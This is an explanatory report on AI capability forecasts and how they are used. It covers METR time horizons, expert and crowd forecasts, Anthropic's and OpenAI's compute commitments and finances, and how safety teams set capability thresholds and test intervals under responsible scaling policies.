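# How AI capability forecasts are used in planning by developers, regulators and safety teams

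## What capability forecasts are and what planners take from them

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. One example is "By 2028 an AI system will write a company's software without human programmers." Another is "There is a one-in-three chance that this will happen by 2028." AI developers use forecasts when they order chips and electricity for models that do not exist yet. Governments use them when they write laws for technology that will have changed by the time the laws take effect. Safety teams, which check whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, use them to decide how soon their tests must be ready.

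Each of these planners prepares for a particular future, called the *planning assumption*. It can differ from the planner's best forecast. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability will most likely arrive in 2032 may sensibly prepare for 2028 if being four years early would do less harm than being one year late.

### Kinds of forecast

The simplest way to forecast AI capabilities is to extend a measured trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known example. Its staff collect tasks, many of them in software, and record how long skilled people take to complete each one. They then run an AI model on the same tasks. The model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizons of the best models have risen roughly exponentially with release date, so a single number, the doubling time, summarises the trend, and anyone can extrapolate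 from it.

The doubling time depends on which years go into the fit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, one forecaster used 4 months and another 4.5. A horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four. Going from 16 hours to a working month (say 167 hours) takes 3.4 doublings, which is a little over a year at the four-month rate and about two years at the seven-month rate.

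METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the best models had already reached that length. In November it published a new edition, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new suite includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did noticeably worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

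In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the trend calculation while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate, which most plans could accommodate. An error in the doubling time, however, would throw the forecast off further with every year of extrapolation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

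Expert surveys collect researchers' estimates of when a milestone will be reached, or how probable it is by a given year, and report the median. The current example is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose latest results are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Researchers know the systems well, but nobody has a track record at predicting human-level AI, and small changes in a question's wording shift the answers a great deal.

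A crowd forecast pools the estimates of many volunteers or traders, who are rewarded for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The site does well on short, precise questions. But to make a question about AGI precise enough to settle, its staff have to narrow the term to something checkable, and a narrower target is usually easier to reach, which makes the forecast date earlier.

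Forecasters use models based on computing power to try to explain why AI progress happens. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation a system comparable to the human brain would need and when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2050. Analysts who put newer trends into the same framework get about 2030. Neither date is very reliable, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude.

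The AI Futures Project runs a current model of this type. It tracks "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better software, and estimates how much of it an *Automated Coder* would need. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first estimated this requirement using METR's time horizons. By August 2026 it had grown unhappy with them, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other measures, company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

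Their simplified uplift model is small enough to work through by hand. Call today's uplift *U*, the uplift of an Automated Coder *U\**, and the doubling time of the quantity (*U* − 1) *d*. Then

$$\text{time to Automated Coder} = d \times \log_2\frac{U^* - 1}{U - 1}$$

The AI Futures Project lists Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs as *U* = 2, *U\** = 20 and *d* = 5 months. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's own employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date six months earlier, to November 2027. Employees probably overrate how much AI helps them, but that would distort the doubling time only if the bias were growing. Kokotajlo chose a slower figure partly in deference to other researchers, including Lifland, who have the impression that the doubling takes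 longer.

The last kind is the narrative scenario. A *scenario* is a described possible future that people use to test or build a plan, and it may carry no probability. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research over the course of 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The authors wanted the details to be specific enough to be worth thinking through, and accepted that any particular one might be unlikely. The scenario also includes numbers that can be checked, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that real progress through 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace.

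### What exactly the date refers to

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that a forecast may put a date on. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The effect on society begins when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when it will affect society, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labour impact until 2045" can both be right.

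*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability into actual use, revenue and economic effect, and its speed is a separate question from the speed of research. The gains from electricity took two to four decades after factories first adopted it to show across American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Neither case shows how long diffusion will take for more capable AI. Even the delay between training a model and releasing it can be hard to see from outside the developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were in internal use but unreleased.

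Two forecast dates can differ for reasons other than the time between stages. In a popular example, a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date in one passage to the need for economic deployment, but elsewhere they list the same 69-year gap among the effects of question wording. The second explanation is safer, so the gap is not a reliable forecast of how long diffusion lasts.

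A current dispute shows how hard the stages are to separate in practice. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. The tasks AI completes there are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam concludes that the charts overstate capability. Slow diffusion could explain some of this gap, since people need time to learn which long tasks they can hand over, but METR's own results on judgement suggest that he is at least partly right about capability. The distinction hardly matters for someone budgeting revenue, because Naam's data are closer to what customers will pay for, while a team guarding against a dangerous ability has more reason to watch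 what a model can do at its best.

### The spread in late 2026

The forecasts below all get called "AGI timelines" in conversation. Their definitions differ at least as much as their dates.

| Source | What it dates | Date or odds | Fine print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
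| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Range across the authors |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Individual medians |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | About 2033 | Lower bar than many definitions |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Date of 50% probability |
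| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (skilled generalist forecasters) | Only if it arrives before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year for AGI, 2050, is conditional on most of its expert panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (medians across a panel do not multiply exactly), so the year with even odds is later. The condition is easy to omit, but a planner who writes "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates the panel's confidence.

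Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have described what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a government pause or a voluntary slowdown.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his Automated Coder median forward from late 2029, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. It cites METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as the biggest reason for the change. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier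 rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

That is serious evidence from people with unusual access, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders are revising their views based on a conclusion they cannot fully check. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the shift towards shorter timelines is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

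### From a forecast to a planning assumption

Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. This conclusion does not depend on his own estimate. Sarma and colleagues tell security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches them unprepared would do much more harm than building evaluation facilities too soon. In both cases the planning assumption depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as the forecast, so two organisations could accept the same forecast and still plan around different years.

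Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six signals in AI forecasts. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier dates are rated "high". The continuation of scaling laws, the regularities that link more computation and data to better performance, is rated "medium", while specific dates and forecasts of economic impact are rated "low". These ratings are judgements about how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts. They come from a review whose text language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked.

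Even the highly rated signals have limits. Investment is a less independent signal than it looks, because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, and some spend mainly because they fear falling behind. Forecast dates can also reverse direction. Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, then moved it earlier again in 2026. Computing power is perhaps the most solid of the three, but tracking it would have given no warning of the acceleration at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training computation.

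Planners need a date to place a purchase order or schedule tests, but the best-rated signals show only that more computation is coming and that informed people now expect capabilities to arrive sooner.

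## How AI developers turn forecasts into compute purchases and budgets

An AI developer has to order computing power long before it knows how good its next models will be or how many customers will pay for them. The most detailed public record of how a company does this is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before a company offers shares to the American public. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 and later postponed its share sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Outsiders therefore know OpenAI's plans mainly from leaks and executives' remarks.

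To decide how much computing power ("compute") to order, a developer forecasts what its models will be able to do, how quickly customers will adopt them, and how much revenue that will bring in. It then reserves the compute that this revenue could pay for. Once the machines are running, a year or two later, it divides them between training new models and serving customers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went through this reasoning with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners, and his hunch was that it would take one to two years. He was more worried about how quickly customers would adopt the technology. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the capability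 after one or two years, or at most five. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes a developer minutes to set up, but large companies adopt it months later than start-ups because lawyers must review it and someone must arrange access for every employee.

Patel suspected that people blame slow diffusion when a model can't do the job. AI workers ought to be easier to take on than human ones, whom firms hire all the time, because an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy one it has already vetted. That is a good reason to expect fast adoption, but the delays Amodei described are mostly on the customer's side, and a better model does not remove them. A company with compute bills to pay needs to know how long those delays last.

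### A trillion dollars of compute

At the start of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $10 billion. By Amodei's account it had grown roughly tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. If *R*₀ is revenue today, *g* the yearly growth factor and *L* the number of years between the order and the bill, then revenue when the bill arrives is

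$$R_L = R_0 \, g^{L}$$

Two years of tenfold growth turn $10 billion into $1 trillion. Two years of fivefold growth turn it into $250 billion, because halving the growth factor quarters the result. Suppose Anthropic had used the first figure and committed itself to $1 trillion a year of compute starting at the end of 2027. (Over five years, the period Amodei assumed, that is a $5 trillion commitment.)

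| What happens to growth | Annualised revenue, end of 2027 | Gap against the compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year, as planned | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly below plan (Amodei's near miss) | $800 billion | $200 billion a year |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion a year |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion a year |

Even the first row leaves nothing for salaries. In the second row, Amodei said, no hedge on earth could save the company from bankruptcy.

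Amodei's conclusion holds up even for a company whose revenue is still multiplying. At fivefold growth, revenue would take a little over ten months to climb from $250 billion to $1 trillion. Over those months the company would owe about $860 billion for compute and take in about $465 billion, leaving roughly $395 billion to borrow or raise. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the offering and a private placement alongside it came to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share sale was the largest on record. A buyer who was wrong only about the growth rate would need nearly four times that sum in under a year, from investors who had just watched it miss its forecast.

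He settled on a compute purchase that would support hundreds of billions in revenue. Anthropic could then serve quite strong demand, though not the full tenfold growth, and would be in financial trouble only if things went badly.

### Patel's objection

This looked inconsistent to Patel. Anthropic had predicted AI with the intellect of a Nobel laureate by late 2026 or early 2027, and human wages total about $50 trillion a year. If such systems were that close, a company should want the biggest data centre it could get. Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a true country of geniuses. If existing firms were slow to employ the geniuses, they could found their own companies or do AI research inside the lab.

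Amodei replied that the industry was already building on something like this scale. He estimated that the compute added in 2026 would draw 10 to 15 gigawatts of electricity, and he expected that figure to triple each year, reaching around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He said no single company could buy $10 trillion of compute for 2027, because nobody could manufacture that much. He added that if a company bought compute for mid-2027 and the geniuses didn't arrive until mid-2028, it would go bankrupt in the meantime.

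This answers the point about outside customers better than the point about research, because AI researchers working inside the lab do not have to wait for a legal department. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring much more than $300 billion would, and Patel said that it would if a competitor was buying the trillion. Neither could put a number on the advantage. The lab still has to pay suppliers on fixed dates, and research gains help with that only once they bring in revenue or persuade investors to wait.

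Finally, Patel argued that Anthropic's spending would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed and said he found it hard to see that revenue arriving later than 2030. The two positions are compatible because Anthropic's purchases reflect its planning assumption, which it deliberately sets below Amodei's forecast. The size of the gap depends on the *planning percentile*, the point in a forecast's probability distribution that a plan aims to meet.

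### How a forecasting error becomes a profit or a loss

Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028. Patel wondered why a company would take profits instead of investing more in the year its technology became most worth investing in. Amodei said that profit in this business mostly reflects errors in predicting demand, and illustrated this with a toy model that used invented numbers.

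A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, while the other half trains new models. The developer makes $50 billion. Because it ordered the compute in advance, the total is fixed, and only the division can change when demand turns out higher or lower than expected. If *C* is the compute bill, *s* the share that serves customers and *m* the revenue from each dollar of serving compute, then

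$$\text{profit} = C\,(m s - 1)$$

In Amodei's example, *m* is 3, so the developer breaks even when a third of its compute serves customers. The middle case below is his example, and the others use the same formula.

| Compute that customers use | Revenue | Left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $33 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
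| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $210 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |

A developer that overestimates demand loses money but has plenty of compute for research, while one that underestimates demand makes a large profit but has little compute left to train its next model.

Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting profits because it was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei denied this and said demand was hard to predict. Patel then questioned fixing training's share of compute at half. He argued that if AI progress is fast and more compute speeds it up, a developer should put more than half into training and forgo the profit. Amodei answered that returns to training are roughly logarithmic, so each further dollar buys less than the one before. In his example, raising the share from 50% to 70% makes the training run 1.4 times as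 large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel replied that the returns on a genius could be high even if they diminish. The right share depends on how much a somewhat better model is worth, and a developer that expects AI to accelerate its own research should value that improvement more than Amodei's example suggests.

Part of the toy model doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that serving customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, although revenue had risen fourteenfold to $16.3 billion. Under the toy model, that growth should have left a smaller share of compute for research. Instead, each dollar of serving compute brought in far more revenue than before (about $6.80, against just over $1), and at least 66% of the compute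 went to training, research and internal use. Amodei had told Patel that demand decides the split, but Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so using most of it for other purposes was a choice. Anthropic does not disclose how it makes that choice.

The model also leaves out every cost except compute. Anthropic's first-half revenue exceeded its compute bill by $7.3 billion, yet Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* gives an operating loss of $693 million. Its other expenses, including salaries, marketing and commissions to the cloud companies that resell Claude, therefore came to about $8 billion.

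Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, because demand jumped long after the amount of compute had been settled. The company made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, then lost $567 million in the third quarter as growth slowed.

The same formula gives a worse result for OpenAI. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, was 33% in 2025, according to *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. At that margin, $50 billion of serving compute supports only about $75 billion of revenue. A developer that spent another $50 billion on training would lose $25 billion even if it had predicted demand perfectly.

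### What happened to Anthropic's plan

In December 2025 Anthropic aimed to more than double its annual revenue in 2026, to about $26 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. The figure probably refers to the annualised rate, since Anthropic's actual revenue for 2025 was only $4.6 billion. Either way the target was far too low, as Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

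The growth rate itself can change quickly. The Tech Portal reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, which puts the second quarter at about $11.5 billion and the first at about $4.7 billion. If revenue kept growing for a year as fast as it did from the first quarter to the second, it would multiply by about 35. At the pace from the second quarter to the third, it would multiply by 4.7. Within six months, Anthropic's annualized growth therefore fell from well above the tenfold rate that Amodei had not dared to plan on to just below the fivefold rate that he had said would ruin a company that had planned on tenfold.

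Anthropic's annualised revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter, still ahead of the roughly $42 billion it would have reached by mid-August if it were on course to grow tenfold during 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slowdown in growth to weaker models, stronger competition from OpenAI and possibly the season, and expects growth to pick up again. He quotes a man who bet against the tenfold growth and now gives himself a 30% chance of winning.

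Anthropic underestimated how much compute it would need and ran short. Amodei was already describing its needs as a "cone of uncertainty" in December 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The company then signed dozens of contracts with suppliers, including former cryptocurrency miners, and looked into converting old coal plants into data centres. Two people familiar with its plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and said it aimed to double that in 2027. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

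Most of that capacity will arrive too late to meet the demand that prompted the orders. In the meantime, Anthropic buys short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, puts the bill for short-term compute at $5.0 billion for a single quarter, compared with $8.9 billion for all of Anthropic's compute in the first half of the year. Underbuying is therefore also expensive, although Anthropic could afford it and a company with a $750 billion budget shortfall could not.

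### What the contracts assume

The total of Anthropic's compute obligations depends on what is counted. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* compares two totals. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade from an earlier confidential prospectus, with about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including conditional spending. The amended filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

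The exit terms matter as much as the totals, because they settle who pays if the forecast is wrong. These are some of the largest deals, as Tom's Hardware describes them:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery, starting in 2026 | Only on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract; Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the compute |
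| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Same terms, with Amazon |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, but it pays only for capacity delivered |

If demand disappoints, Anthropic can cut about $3.1 billion a month in spending by giving notice on the SpaceXAI deal. SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, can also give notice. Cape Fear Advisors point out that either company can end the deal before the capacity meant to replace it arrives, and that some of this capacity depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic could therefore run short of compute if demand is high and SpaceXAI ends the deal before the replacement capacity is ready.

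These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic must grow to meet its commitments. It owes $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, about a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could probably get through that year without growing. It owes a further $381 billion between then and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. To match that, revenue has to reach 1.7 times the third-quarter pace, and somewhat more to cover other costs. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach 1.7 times that pace in four months.

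The $900 billion in purchases is therefore very cautious compared with Amodei's forecast of trillions before 2030, even though the sum sounds reckless. It is also a minimum, and Zvi expects Anthropic to need more.

The risk is that revenue could fall. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warns that slow growth could lead to defaults on its loans. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time. Their spending could therefore shrink quickly if a rival released a better model.

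Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the losses on some of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, because lenders have little evidence of how such a young company would cope with a downturn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* calls this vendor-supported financing. It makes borrowing cheaper, but companies that profit from selling the equipment are then also backing the forecast that justifies buying it. Google and Amazon also each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares. These ties are one more reason not to treat heavy investment as independent evidence for the forecast.

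The filing also contains assumptions about capability and demand. Zvi reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mint reports that the company in effect suggests a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value that knowledge workers produced worldwide in 2025. That figure describes how much work AI might one day do, and doesn't help decide how many chips to order for 2028.

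### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI's public numbers have moved a long way in both directions.

| Projection | Compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before February 2026 | $1.4 trillion for 30 gigawatts | Not given |
| Reuters and CNBC, February 2026 | About $600 billion through 2030 | More than $280 billion by 2030 |
| Presentation seen by the Financial Times, later in 2026 | About $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 | $36 billion in 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030 |

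Altman's $1.4 trillion was the cost of building a certain amount of capacity and may include spending after 2030, so the fall to $600 billion may not be a cut. In the later increase, projected compute spending rose by about 43% and projected revenue for 2030 by about 25%, so OpenAI now expects to spend more on compute for each dollar it earns.

In the latest version, OpenAI expects $840 billion of revenue over the five years, which is less than its compute bill alone. Other spending of $262 billion brings the total shortfall to $278 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and, on its own projections, could use up that money in 2028. The plan assumes that revenue grows by an average of 77% a year, which is well below any rate Amodei discussed but still leaves little room for error. If revenue were 10% lower over the period and spending stayed the same, the shortfall would grow by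 $84 billion, or 30%.

Amodei complained to Patel that some competitors, whom he did not name, had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. OpenAI does forecast its finances, and its 2025 revenue of $13 billion exceeded its projection of $10 billion, according to Business Standard. But Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025, nearly three times its revenue. A company that spends this much can still be at financial risk even if it beats its revenue forecast.

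The big technology companies can take larger risks because they have profitable businesses to fall back on. In February 2026 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital investment during the year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. Amazon and Alphabet can also rent out unused servers, so a mistake about one AI developer's growth costs them much less than it costs the developer. But if the whole industry has overestimated demand, they may not find other customers for those servers.

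Server owners must also estimate how long the machines will stay useful, and this estimate directly affects their reported profits. A company that spends $60 billion on servers and expects them to last six years records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects five years, the annual cost is $12 billion, though it has paid the same cash. Amazon has reportedly shortened its estimate, citing the pace of AI, while Meta has lengthened its own. Rapid progress can justify either decision, because better chips make old ones uneconomic sooner, but even old servers earn money while demand for compute exceeds supply. In Amodei's trillion-dollar example, payments run for five years, as do Anthropic's leases with Broadcom. A developer that signs such a lease is also betting that the chips will still be worth running in year five.

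## How safety teams use forecasts to set thresholds, test dates and research plans

Most large developers have built their safety policies around tests rather than forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive. If a safety team finds a dangerous ability in a model before the defences are ready, it can do little except hold the model back, whereas a developer that underestimates demand can still buy short-term compute at a premium. To avoid having to hold a model back, the team could forecast when the ability will arrive and work backwards from that date to schedule the defences.

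METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve published policies. Nine of them contain *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A threshold usually comes with an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears, no matter when that happens. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to apply a standard called ASL-3 to any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. That standard guards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

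If-then commitments, which are promises to adopt certain safeguards if AI gains a certain capability, are attractive because people don't have to agree on when that will happen. Someone who expects AI to help with bioweapons in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2047 can make the same promise. If the second person is right, the developer will have spent little beyond the cost of some testing. Holden Karnofsky argued along these lines in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

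The promise still depends on forecasts, because developers test only at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and a company cannot hire and organise that many people in the week after a bad test result. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set out to become better at finding weaknesses in its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026, so by the company's account the work took seven and a half months.

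### How early the alarm has to sound

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours (an invented figure). The developer tests every *T* months, and horizons double every *D* months, so between two tests they grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*). The worst case is a model that scores just below the alarm level, because nobody will test again for *T* months. If its successor is to be no more than barely dangerous by then, the alarm level *A* can be no higher than

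$$A = \frac{X}{2^{T/D}}$$

where *X* is the danger level. The gap between *A* and *X* is the *safety margin*.

This makes sure that the alarm sounds in time, but the safeguards may not exist yet. If the developer starts building them only when the alarm sounds, and needs *L* months, the formula becomes

$$A = \frac{X}{2^{(T+L)/D}}$$

The table assumes a test every six months. The last column adds seven and a half months of building, the time Anthropic needed for its red-teaming goal.

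| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alarm level, safeguards ready | Alarm level, safeguards still to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 14 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 89 days | 4.2 times | 10 hours | 1.6 hours |

According to METR's figures, the best models passed a time horizon of 1.6 hours during 2025, when they were still far from 40 hours. If a developer had set its alarm at 1.6 hours, it should already have been building safeguards when the alarm went off. At that rate of progress, a developer that wants safeguards ready in time has to start building them based on a forecast, which if-then commitments were supposed to make unnecessary.

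If the developer overestimates the doubling time, its models can pass the 40-hour level between tests. Suppose it assumes seven months and sets its alarm at 22 hours, but horizons are actually doubling every four months. If a model falls just short of the alarm, a successor will reach 40 hours about three and a half months later, two and a half months before the next test.

Testing more often helps with the first part of the problem. At a four-month doubling time, the alarm could be set at 24 hours instead of 14 if tests ran every three months. But more frequent testing doesn't shorten the building time, and good tests are slow. Anthropic tried a three-month interval but moved to six months in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), teams were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones.

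A threshold is also useful only within the range that tests can measure reliably. The tasks METR had in May 2026 were reliable only up to 16 hours, so nobody could have trusted an alarm set at 22 hours.

Most real thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help. They are not defined by time horizon, and no formula converts "significantly helps a novice make a weapon" into hours. The closest exception was a checkpoint in Anthropic's 2025 policy. When a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, Anthropic would aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place, and would begin testing for the full AI research thresholds. Even this early warning was imprecise, because going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or 14 months at the slowest rate in the table and six months at the fastest.

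The calculation also assumes smooth growth. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A sudden jump could take a model from below the alarm level to above the danger level in a single training run, whatever the average doubling time.

### Measuring the gap in compute

Safety teams can schedule tests by effective compute to avoid guessing a doubling time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and a sixfold safety buffer. If the warning threshold were one-sixth of the effective compute needed for a dangerous model, a model just below that threshold would reach at most two-thirds of the dangerous amount by the next test. Faster progress would bring the tests closer together.

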